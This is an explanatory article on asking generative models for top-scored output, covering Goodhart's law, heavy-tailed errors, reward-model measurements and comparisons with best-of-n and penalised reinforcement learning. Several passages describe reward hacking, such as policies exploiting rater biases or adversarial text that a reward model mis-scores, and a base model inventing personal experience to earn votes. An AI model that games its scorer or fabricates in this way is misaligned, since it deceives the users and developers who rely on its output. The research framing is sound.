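# Conditioning generators on extreme quality or popularity scores

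## Asking a generator for top-scored content

A generative model learns patterns from many examples, such as text, images or recorded behaviour, and produces new material of the same sort. Developers sometimes label every example with a score before training, such as the upvotes a post received, a customer's star rating or the points an agent collected in a game. A user can then ask the trained model for material with a chosen score, which researchers call conditioning on the score. The obvious score to choose is the highest one.

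Suppose a developer trains a language model on posts from a forum, each with its upvote count written above it. Most of the posts have fewer than twenty upvotes. A user who wants the best post the forum could produce enters 50,000 in the upvote field and lets the model write the post. But the model learned only what posts with a given count look like. Some posts with 50,000 upvotes are superb explanations, while others are well-timed jokes or shocking stories that nobody checked. Which kind the user gets depends on how posts earn votes on that forum and on how many posts with counts near 50,000 were in the training data.

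### How a score tag works

A small hobby project comes close to this case. The blog post *Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well* describes how its author fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on Reddit posts. The posts already had scores from Reddit, which the author changed only by raising negative ones to zero. The author then added a score tag to the text of each post, a line such as "Score: 500" above the title and body.

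Training used ordinary prediction, adjusting the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable given the text so far. This procedure does not favour high scores. A post with 2 upvotes is as useful for training as one with 2,000, since each shows what text follows its score. To generate a post, the user fills in the score line with a target value, and the model continues from there.

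Bayes' rule describes what a model that had learned its data perfectly would return:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{score}) \;\propto\; p(\text{text}) \times p(\text{score} \mid \text{text})$$

The factor p(text) is how common the text is in the data, whatever its score. The factor p(score | text) is how often a text like that receives the score. Quality matters only to the extent that it affects the votes.

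For example, suppose a million posts include 10,000 excellent explanations and 200,000 jokes, and that one in 1,000 of the explanations reaches 50,000 upvotes, compared with one in 5,000 of the jokes. Then ten explanations and forty jokes reach that score. A user who asks for 50,000 upvotes gets four jokes for every explanation, even though an explanation is five times as likely to reach that score.

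The factor p(score | text) also covers every route by which a text and a score come to occur together, including some that run backwards. The author of the Reddit project asked for a post announcing a health app at scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The sample at 100 ended with "EDIT: Lots of good feedback, thanks everyone!", and the sample at 10 had a similar note. On the real site such thanks come after the votes and replies, so they are good evidence of a popular post and do nothing to make one. (The author printed one sample per setting and judged them by eye, so the samples illustrate the mechanism and measure nothing.)

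*Virtual Comments*, an essay by the writer Gwern, reports a more troublesome version. Oliver Habryka had shown Gwern text from a base model (one trained only to predict text) conditioned on high votes from the forum LessWrong. Highly rated comments there often contain citations or personal experience, and the model made some up. Gwern gives the example of a reply to a proposal that X might be helpful, in which the commenter claims to have tried X over a hundred times without success. That comment would deserve its votes if it were true, but the model cannot check whether it is.

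A score may also measure something other than the quality of the writing. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on text preceded by labels, including the star ratings of product reviews. The model wrote a review praising a hair product when given the label "Rating: 5.0" and one complaining about a flimsy phone case when given "Rating: 1.0". The five-star review is no better written than the one-star review, because customers had rated the products rather than the reviews.

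The same rule limits how much a tag can help. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) describes an agent that chooses at random between two levers, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioned on success, the agent pulls the better lever with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would give 0.505. The gain from conditioning is small because success is weak evidence of which lever the agent pulled. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on the outcome one cares about never makes that outcome rarer. Any harm must therefore come from conditioning on a proxy score or from a network that has learned the conditional distribution badly.

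### Why developers use tags, and where the idea came from

A model trained by plain imitation copies bad work along with good. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* points out that language models tend to continue buggy code with more bugs and to repeat back the opinions in a prompt, because the training text does the same. A developer could delete the poor examples, but they contain most of what there is to learn about the language or the task. Tagging examples by quality lets the developer keep them all. The model trains on both good and bad work, and the user asks for the good. The hope is that the model will imitate the best human work without a separate optimiser. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a model by trial and reward, and is expensive and sensitive to its settings.

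The method developed in two fields in 2019. Keskar and colleagues published their control codes for text in September. In December, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* that an agent should receive reward as an input, as a command to obtain a given amount of reward within a given time. The agent would learn through supervised training which actions had accompanied which rewards. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) ran the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*.

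Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), a group at Berkeley, independently reached nearly the same algorithm in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They observed that a mediocre run is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre result, so every recorded run can serve as expert data for its own return, the total reward the agent collected. In their derivation, the agent imitates past behaviour at each level of return, and somebody raises the requested return. Imitation doesn't improve behaviour at a given level, so all the gain comes from raising the target. This gives users an incentive to raise it a great deal.

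The best-known version came two years later. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained the kind of network that underlies GPT language models to predict the next action from returns, situations and actions. It did not estimate the value of situations or use a policy gradient, the standard tool for pushing an agent towards reward. In the paper's opening illustration, the training data are random walks on a graph, and the agent loses a point for every step before it reaches the goal. When asked for the highest possible return, the model finds the shortest path, even though it was never shown expert routes. The example represents the method fairly, but its score measures exactly what is wanted, since fewer steps means a shorter path, whereas upvotes have no such exact relation to good writing.

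### Exact values, thresholds and good/bad tags

"A top score" can mean several things to a model, depending on how the developer set up the tags.

The forum user who enters 50,000 has asked for an exact value. The data may have no post with exactly that count, so the network has to estimate from posts with similar counts, which works only if there are enough of them. If 50,000 is higher than any count in the data, Bayes' rule no longer determines the answer, because there are no such posts to learn from. The network extrapolates, and the result depends on its architecture and training as much as on the forum. Schmidhuber deliberately proposed going beyond the data in this way, and suggested that one might ask for twice the largest reward so far. Kumar and colleagues trained only on returns that had occurred, and raised the target as the agent's results improved. Experiments are needed to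 find out how well agents perform under extreme targets.

A threshold request is for anything above a stated score. Schmidhuber added a "more than" switch and trained it by relabelling runs. A run that earned 80 points, for example, can be relabelled as one that earned more than 40, or more than 60. Far more runs satisfy a threshold than match any single value, so the model has more to learn from. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) found that agents could learn commands that state a relation between a number and the return, at least in a simple choice among levers and in balancing a pole on a cart.

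The coarsest tag has two values, good and bad. Chen and colleagues mention 1 for success and 0 for failure as a possible prompt. When success is a matter of fact, such as whether a program passes its tests, this tag loses little information. With upvotes, someone has to choose a cutoff, and Russo treats any such cutoff as a proxy whose agreement with the real aim can weaken as the cutoff rises. A practical advantage of a two-valued tag is that it limits how extreme a request can be. The developer fixes the cutoff before training, so if "good" means the best tenth of the data, the user cannot request the best thousandth.

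### What a rare score costs

Asking a generator for the top 0.1% changes its output distribution more than asking for the top 10%. Let p be the probability that the model, with no score requested, would produce something that qualifies. Conditioning removes everything that does not qualify and multiplies the probability of everything that does by 1/p. The standard measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new outputs. Here that ratio is always 1/p, so the divergence is −log p. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives this result and adds that, of all distributions that always meet the requirement, the conditioned one is closest to the original.

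| Request | Divergence, −log p (natural log) | Largest multiplication of any output's probability | Greatest possible share of a flaw found in 1 of 10,000 ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,000 | 100% |

The last column shows why the departure matters. A flaw too rare for anyone to notice in ordinary use cannot become common in a top-10% sample, whatever its relation to the score, but it can make up a tenth of a top-0.1% sample if it attracts votes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern that stricter selection draws outputs from further outside the range that people had reason to trust. The figure limits how different the new outputs can be, but doesn't measure whether they are worse.

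For upvotes, the text shifts by at most −log p, and by exactly that much when the text alone determines the score. When luck also affects the score, the text shifts by less, and the rest of −log p reflects the luck of past posts, which does not carry over to a newly generated post.

Generating outputs until one qualifies produces the same distribution, but slowly. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that an output qualifies, so the top 10% takes about ten attempts and the top 0.1% about a thousand. This method scores every output before accepting it. A tagged model writes something that resembles high-scoring work in one attempt, but nobody has scored the result.

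Two related methods recur in the evidence. Best-of-n, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines it, generates n outputs from the original model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to raise the average score of its outputs, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

Conditioning on a top score closely resembles best-of-n sampling and penalised reinforcement learning. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n. For a thousand outputs this gives 5.9, one unit less than the divergence from requesting the top 0.1%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the target of penalised reinforcement learning is the original distribution multiplied by exp(score/β), where β sets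 the strength of the penalty. This is also Bayes' rule, with the score as evidence and no sharp cutoff. The procedures still differ. *Take 13*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that reinforcement learning pushes toward the highest achievable score even if that means exploiting the raters' biases, while conditioning on a score that people regularly achieve keeps the variety of the data and exploits those biases less. The post acknowledges that the exploitation grows as the requested score becomes more extreme.

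### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is known as Goodhart’s law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms behind it. They describe someone who has a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and keeps the cases where M is at least some threshold c. Asking a generator for content with at least c upvotes is the same kind of selection, with upvotes as M and quality as G.

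Regressional Goodhart arises because selection on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. When M is very large, G and the noise are probably both large, so G is predictably smaller than M. A post with 50,000 upvotes, for example, was probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, and its size depends on the noise's distribution.

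Extremal Goodhart arises because cases with extreme proxy values may differ from the ordinary cases in which people observed the proxy's relation to the goal. The relationship may have been only approximately right, as when a straight line fits the middle of the data but misses a bend further out. Or the regime may change, so that a different process produces the extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. On the forum, votes might track usefulness well among posts with 5 to 500 upvotes, which regular members read and judge, but track something else among posts that have spread to millions of strangers.

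The two mechanisms often occur together, but their effects differ. In the simple regressional model, with well-behaved noise, the selected posts are still better than average, though not as good as expected from their scores. Under extremal Goodhart, they may not be better than average, and the post with 50,000 upvotes can be worse than the one with 500.

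## Why a top score overstates quality

For a forum post, the simple model of regressional Goodhart from Manheim and Garrabrant is

$$U = V + X$$

where U is the score, V is the quality and X is the error, meaning everything that moved the score without making the post better or worse, such as the hour it went up. Assume for now that quality and error are independent, so that a bad post is as likely to get lucky as a good one. A request for a top score is then a request for a large sum. The sum may be large because of V or because of X, and the split depends mostly on how often the error takes extreme values.

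### Normal errors

Let quality and error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of any particular score:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the average quality of posts that score exactly u. A post with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. The table compares the highest-scoring posts with the "true best", an equal number of posts with the highest actual quality.

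| Posts kept | Average score | Average quality | Average quality of the true best | Share of kept posts that are among the true best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 47% |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 27% |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 17% |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 3.96 | 10% |

The score is double the quality in every row, and the gap in quality between the selected posts and the true best grows from about 0.5 to about 1.2. But quality also rises with each row, and among the top 0.1% by score, fewer than one post in a thousand is worse than the forum's average. With this kind of noise, users get lower quality than the score suggests, but they have no reason to ask for a lower score.

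Expected quality still rises with a noisier score, but more slowly. If the error has variance 4, a score of u implies an expected quality of only u/5, and the top 0.1% by score have an average quality of 1.51.

In the equal-variance model, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all posts, 0.38 within the top 10% by score, and 0.25 within the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the combination of vanishing correlation and rising quality "benign". A moderator who saw that votes barely predicted quality among the most popular posts might wrongly conclude that votes had stopped being useful, even though selecting by votes had raised the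 quality of that group.

### Top in score, seldom top in quality

The last column of the table shows how often two related quantities are extreme together, which Sibuya (1960) studied in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. According to *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, he showed that two jointly normal variables with any correlation below 1 are asymptotically independent, or tail independent. *Testing for tail independence* gives the usual definition: as the cutoff rises, the probability that one variable exceeds it, given that the other does, goes to zero. So the 47% in the first row falls to 10% by the last, and would keep falling towards zero as the cutoff rose further. A score that correlates more strongly with quality slows the fall, but only a perfect correlation would stop it.

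*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives an intuitive explanation. The fastest servers in tennis are good players, but they aren't the best. Lewis argues that this would happen even if fast serves did no harm to a player's game, because other things matter too and far more people are slightly less extreme. He uses a ratio of about 500 people at three standard deviations above the mean to every 10 at four.

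The same calculation applies to posts. Of 500 posts with quality 3, about 11 will have an error above 2 and so score more than 5. Of 10 posts with quality 4, which need an error above 1 to score that high, one or two will. The top of the forum is therefore mostly very good posts that had a lot of luck, and most of the excellent ones are further down.

Lewis adds that the top scorer remains the best bet, since nobody knows which of the lower-scoring candidates is better. (One of his figures is too gloomy. He says that if a predictor explains half the variance, someone four standard deviations up on the predictor should be two up on the outcome. The multiplier is the correlation rather than its square, so the answer is 2.8.)

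### Errors with heavy tails

This relies on how rare extreme values are under a normal distribution, whose density falls as exp(−x²/2). If a post has a score of 6, quality 3 with error 3 has a likelihood proportional to e⁻⁹, while quality 0 with error 6 has e⁻¹⁸. The even split is about 8,000 times more likely.

If both densities fall only as exp(−√|x|), a post with a score of 100 is about 60 times likelier to have average quality and an error of 100 (likelihood proportional to e⁻¹⁰) than quality and error of 50 each (e⁻¹⁴·¹). A single huge value is then more probable than two fairly large ones. That value is equally likely to be quality or error if their tails are identical, but it's nearly always error if the error has the heavier tail.

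A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens to a user who asks for a score of at least t under such an error. An earlier forum post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, has essentially the same proof. Quality and error are still independent, and the theorem needs three conditions:

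- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as one error does, because either can get there alone.
- The error's tail is heavier than quality's by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

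so the posts that meet a sufficiently extreme request are, on average, no better than posts picked at random. The heart of the proof is that a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. A post of quality 2 needs an error of t − 2 to reach the cutoff and a post of quality 0 needs t, and when t is enormous these have almost the same probability. Being good hardly improves a post's chances, so the selected posts have the same mix of quality as the whole forum.

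The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the error's tail falls faster than any exponential (precisely, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero). If quality also has no upper bound, average quality grows without limit as the requested score rises. An exponential error lies on the boundary between the two cases, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out its effect when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the requested score passes 1, raising it further doesn't change average quality, which stays at about 0.90 when the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 when the average error is 1, not much above the unselected average of 0.50.

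They also study an error whose tail follows a power law. As a simple example, let quality again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error exceed x with probability (0.1/x)³, for any x above 0.1. Across all posts, the score tracks quality closely, with a correlation of 0.96. But for a cutoff t of 1.1 or above, the average quality of the selected posts is t/(2t − 1), which falls from about 0.92 at t = 1.1 toward 0.5, the average for all posts, as the cutoff rises.

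| Score requested | Posts that qualify | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Any | All | 0.50 |
| At least 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| At least 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Requesting a higher score improves the posts up to about the top 8%. Beyond that, each further increase makes them worse, until almost all of the gain is lost.

It is hard to predict the point at which stricter selection starts to lower quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb based on the overall correlation, under which a proxy with correlation 0.9 is safe only down to the top 49%, and one with correlation 0.99 down to the top 14%. The rule is very rough. In the example above, it would allow selection only down to the top 30%, well short of the peak, and in the equal-variance normal model it would rule out any selection, although stricter selection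 always helps there. In another of their cases, where the proxy is extremely accurate and quality also has a power-law tail, though a much lighter one than the error's, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million. The theorem describes a limit, and a given forum may not have enough posts to get near it.

A reader of the original forum posts objected to the word "catastrophic" because the limit is the unselected average, where the user started, so a company might read the theorem as a promise that the worst case does no harm. The posters replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network learning a new skill becomes no better at an old one than an untrained network. They also argued that the starting point may itself be bad, and that a safety method that leaves a model unchanged has failed.

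*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof that, when quality and error are independent, selecting posts with a score of at least t cannot lower average quality. If the error is fixed at any value x, the selected posts are those with quality of at least t − x, and discarding posts below a quality cutoff cannot lower the average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when the error varies.

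### Which tail do real scores have?

The theorems leave an empirical question, which Kwa and colleagues tested on two open reward models, trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. The researchers gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). They also had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

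The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text, since random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study also included a direct search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama output, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original, as much as asking for the top one in 600,000 outputs, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Under a heavy-tailed reward, the same divergence should raise the average far more.

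This is moderately good news for selection by those two models. But the 2024 result comes from small models, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tests measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of its error. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but not always. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi were still calling for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

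For votes, the tail of the error is what matters, measured on the scale where quality and error add, so the shape of the vote distribution doesn't settle the question either. Asking for at least 50,000 upvotes selects the same posts as asking for a natural logarithm of at least 10.8. If quality and luck multiply to produce the count, their logarithms add, and the error in the logarithm may have a thin tail even when the raw counts are very uneven.

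### When error depends on quality

The most common objection to the theorems was that nobody should expect quality and error to be independent. One reader gave the example of an expert judging research proposals. The expert's opinion is a good guide to ordinary proposals, but extremely clever manipulation in a proposal makes that opinion unreliable, and the resulting error doesn't behave like random noise. The authors agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They chose it to study regressional Goodhart, though one of them thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall. They expected similar results to hold if the assumption were relaxed somewhat.

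Some kinds of dependence between quality and error do little damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that both are normally distributed and allow them to be correlated. They find that average quality still rises in proportion to the requested score, provided quality varies more than error.

But light-tailed error alone does not guarantee that expected quality grows without limit as the score rises. In an example from the forum discussion, quality is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. On the forum, this would mean that people judge very good and very bad posts accurately and disagree only about the middling ones. The error is light-tailed and has no bias at any level of quality. If it were independent of quality, with variance 4 throughout, expected quality at a score of u would be u/5, which grows without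 limit.

A direct calculation puts the limit of average quality in this example at 1, although the discussion gives it as 0 and Kwa and colleagues repeat that figure in their paper. A post can reach an enormous score t with quality t and no error, which has a likelihood that falls as exp(−t²/2), or with middling quality v and an error of t − v, which has a likelihood that falls as exp(−(t − v)²/8). The second is far more common. Within the middling range, though, a higher v still raises the likelihood by a factor of about exp(tv/4), so as t grows, the selected posts concentrate near the top of that range. Average quality is 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.96 at a score of 100.

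The outcome is therefore better than the paper describes, but the lesson is the same. Quality stops rising at one standard deviation above average, however high a score the user requests, because people score excellent posts more accurately. Those posts never get the lucky errors that would give them the highest scores.

When the error in a score depends on the item's quality, requesting a higher score can also make the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse items. As the requested score rises, average quality falls without limit, because extremely high scores come mostly from extremely large errors, and the worst items are the most likely to have them.

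Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, in which quality cannot go below 0 and averages 1, and low-quality items tend to have larger errors. If the tail of the error distribution falls as the inverse square of the error's size, items that score above 100 have an average quality of about one ten-thousandth. If the tail is lighter and falls as the inverse fourth power, their average quality is about one hundred-millionth, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the item was bad. When errors are independent of quality, the opposite is true, and lighter tails are safer.

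Kwa and colleagues found that reward models appeared to have light tails. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing hard for a reward model's score would not eventually lower true quality, yet earlier experiments had found that it does. They think this happens because error and quality are related, and suggest that text with a large positive error has features that people dislike. They acknowledge other explanations, including heavier tails in the reward models used in the earlier experiments. Error and quality would also be related in a forum that mixes kinds of content, such as jokes and explanations.

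### Whether conditioning is gentler than training

Reinforcement learning on the same score faces the same error, and *Take 13* has already supplied one argument that it exploits the error more. A small model from another forum discussion makes the argument exact. Suppose a language model blends three internal tendencies. The first, a, makes text both true and persuasive. The second, b, makes it true without affecting persuasiveness, and the third, c, makes it persuasive without affecting truth. With weights α, β and γ that add up to 1, the output has

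$$T = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad P = \alpha a + \gamma c$$

where T is truth and P is persuasiveness. The developer wants T and can measure only P.

If a, b and c vary independently and normally, conditioning on a persuasiveness of p gives

$$E[T \mid P = p] = E[T] + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma_a^2}{\alpha^2\sigma_a^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_c^2}\,\bigl(p - E[P]\bigr)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each tendency. The fraction is positive whenever the first tendency has any weight, so truth rises steadily with the persuasiveness requested. For example, let the weights be a third each, the standard deviations 1, and the averages 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. An ordinary output then has truth 0.67 and persuasiveness 1. Outputs with persuasiveness 2 have an average truth of 1.17.

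In this model, reinforcement learning changes the weights. It moves all the weight to c, which yields the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. The resulting text has an average persuasiveness of 2, the same as in the conditioned case, but a truth of 0. Conditioning selects highly persuasive outputs regardless of why they are persuasive, and many of them were persuasive because they were true. Training uses only the most efficient way to be persuasive. If a had yielded more persuasiveness than c, training would have moved all the weight to a, and truth would have risen as well.

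The drawback of this advantage is that only about one ordinary output in 59 has a persuasiveness of 2 or more, while the trained model reaches that level on average.

The model's builders did not rely heavily on it. It forces a trade-off because it lets only three of the network's weights change. A network that could represent any distribution would not face that constraint, and ideal reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty would act on it much as conditioning does. They also pointed out that best-of-n exploits errors in reward models without any training, so the mechanism in their example cannot be the whole explanation.

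Heavy-tailed rewards raise a different concern about training. Suppose the reward exceeds r with probability 1/r³. Outputs with a reward above 1,000 then occur once in a billion. A policy that produced them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 15, and its divergence from the original model would be 0.15, far less than the 2.3 for requesting the top 10%. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, the average can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out a policy that writes ordinary text 99% of the time and exploits the scorer the rest of the time. They note that training may not produce such a policy and think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

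A participant in the forum discussion gave a more extreme example. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so the user sees the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 attempts. Penalised reinforcement learning weights sentences by exp(reward/β), so the penalty strength β would have to exceed about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence from making up most of the output. Training would then have almost no effect on the ordinary sentences, because one with reward 100 would get only about 1.4% more weight than one with reward 0.

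A threshold is safer here because it makes no difference how far an output's score exceeds it. That protection depends on where the user sets the threshold, since conditioning on a reward above 100 leaves only the adversarial sentence.

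## When top scores come from a different kind of content

Votes can track quality well across a whole forum but poorly among the top posts, because those posts may come from a small group that has little effect at ordinary scores. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and it can occur without heavy tails, even in a forum where every distribution is normal.

### A forum with a few sensational posts

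In an invented forum, 99% of posts are ordinary and 1% are sensational. The quality of ordinary posts is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each post's score is its quality plus independent noise with the same variance, as in the previous section's equal-variance model. Every sensational post has a quality of −1, worse than 84% of ordinary posts, and the scores of sensational posts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

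Sensational posts are no more popular on average than ordinary ones, but their scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 3 compared with 1.4. A larger share of them therefore score very low or very high.

| Score requested | Posts that qualify | Share that are sensational | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | All | 1% | −0.01 |
| Above 2 | 8% | 3% | 1.25 |
| Above 3.25 | 1.2% | 12% | 1.54 |
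| Above 4 | 1 in 310 | 28% | 1.30 |
| Above 5 | 1 in 1,500 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Above 6 | 1 in 4,200 | 95% | −0.81 |

Requesting roughly the top 1% works well here. Stricter requests return worse posts, and past a cutoff of about 5.1 the selected posts are worse on average than a post picked at random. The ordinary posts that score above 6 are excellent, with an average quality of 3.15, but sensational posts outnumber them about 21 to 1.

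Bayes' rule shows how suddenly the change comes. Among posts that score exactly u, the odds that a post is sensational are

$$\frac{P(\text{sensational} \mid u)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid u)} \approx 0.0048 \times e^{7u^2/36}$$

which is about 1 to 96 at a score of 2, 1 to 9 at a score of 4, and 5 to 1 at a score of 6. It follows that a tag with an exact value is milder than a threshold at the same number. Posts that score exactly 4 have an average quality of 1.71, compared with 1.30 for posts above 4, because the threshold also lets in the fives and sixes.

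A developer would have trouble spotting the problem in advance. Score and quality correlate at 0.69 across the whole forum, and would correlate at 0.71 without the sensational posts. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about ten sensational ones, of which perhaps one would score above 4. Even if the forum had a tenth as many sensational posts, they would still make up 67% of the posts scoring above 6 and 96% of those above 7.

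The sensational posts reach the top because their scores are so spread out. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, they would almost disappear from the top, and raising the cutoff would keep improving the results. The theorem that protects against light-tailed error doesn't help in the example as it stands, because the error depends on the kind of post.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a category for this situation, where the metric has an additional cause that its user ignored. If that cause is distributed like the noise the user already expected, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If it has a different distribution, the relation between metric and goal changes at the extremes. Sensationalism is the second kind of cause, because its effect on scores has twice the spread of ordinary posts' scores.

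A reversal can also happen without a separate class of bad items. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, study selection repeated over several periods. They treat an agent's performance in each period as skill plus noise, with skill unrelated to risk-taking. They find that the survivors' average skill may rise at first and later fall. One condition is that the noise in consecutive periods is dependent. On a forum, something similar might happen if early votes move a post up the page and so bring it more votes.

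### Why a high cutoff selects for volatility

In the invented forum, a cutoff selects sensational posts because their scores vary widely. Russo analyses the same effect for an agent choosing among actions and shows when conditioning stops being safe.

Suppose an agent picks action a with probability π₀(a), that the action succeeds with probability Q(a), and that V is the overall success rate. An agent that imitates only the successful attempts then picks each action with probability

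$$\pi_+(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{Q(a)}{V}$$

Actions that succeed more often than average become more common, and the others rarer. When the agent makes a single choice, its success rate rises by the variance of Q divided by V. A variance cannot be negative, so exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. Russo's proof extends this guarantee to sequences of choices.

The result concerns outcomes that either succeed or fail. For graded outcomes, Russo rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its reward. An attempt with a reward of 0.9 is labeled a success 90% of the time. The label's average equals the reward the user cares about, so the guarantee still holds.

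Most people would instead call an attempt successful if its reward exceeds some cutoff. That makes success a proxy, even though the reward itself is exactly what the user wants. Russo's Proposition 7.1 compares the two labels at any given state s:

$$\frac{A(s,\tilde\pi_+)}{A(s,\pi_+)} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \;\times\; \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(A(s,a),\, \tilde A(s,a)\bigr)$$

The left-hand side is the gain in true reward from conditioning on the proxy, divided by the gain from conditioning on the faithful label. Russo defines both gains for a change of policy at that one step. On the right, A(s, a) is an action's true advantage, or how much better than average it does, and the version with a tilde is its advantage in clearing the cutoff. I is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, so the first factor measures how much more sharply the proxy distinguishes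 between actions than the faithful label does. The second factor is the correlation between the two advantages. A sharper proxy multiplies the gain if this correlation is positive and the loss if it is negative.

Russo illustrates this with a row of 100 levers. Ninety-nine are volatile, with an average reward of 0.5 and most outcomes near 0 or 1. The other is reliable and gives a reward of about 0.9 nearly every time. At first the agent pulls levers at random. Russo plots how the improvement changes with the cutoff. The figures below come from the same reward distributions, averaged over the randomly chosen shapes of the volatile levers' distributions.

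| What counts as success | Reliable lever succeeds | Average volatile lever succeeds | Chance of pulling the reliable lever afterwards | Average reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.5040 |
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.5071 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.5121 |
| Reward above 0.9 | 58% | 21% | 2.7% | 0.5109 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 25% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.5065 |
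| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.5009 |

The improvements are small because only one lever in a hundred is good. A cutoff of 0.8 gives about 2.6 times the gain of the faithful label, since the reliable lever nearly always exceeds it and the volatile ones usually don't. The gain peaks a little above that cutoff and turns negative at about 0.97. From there on, the reliable lever exceeds the cutoff less often than a typical volatile one, because it rarely returns more than its usual 0.9. The most volatile levers return more than 0.99 about one time in seven.

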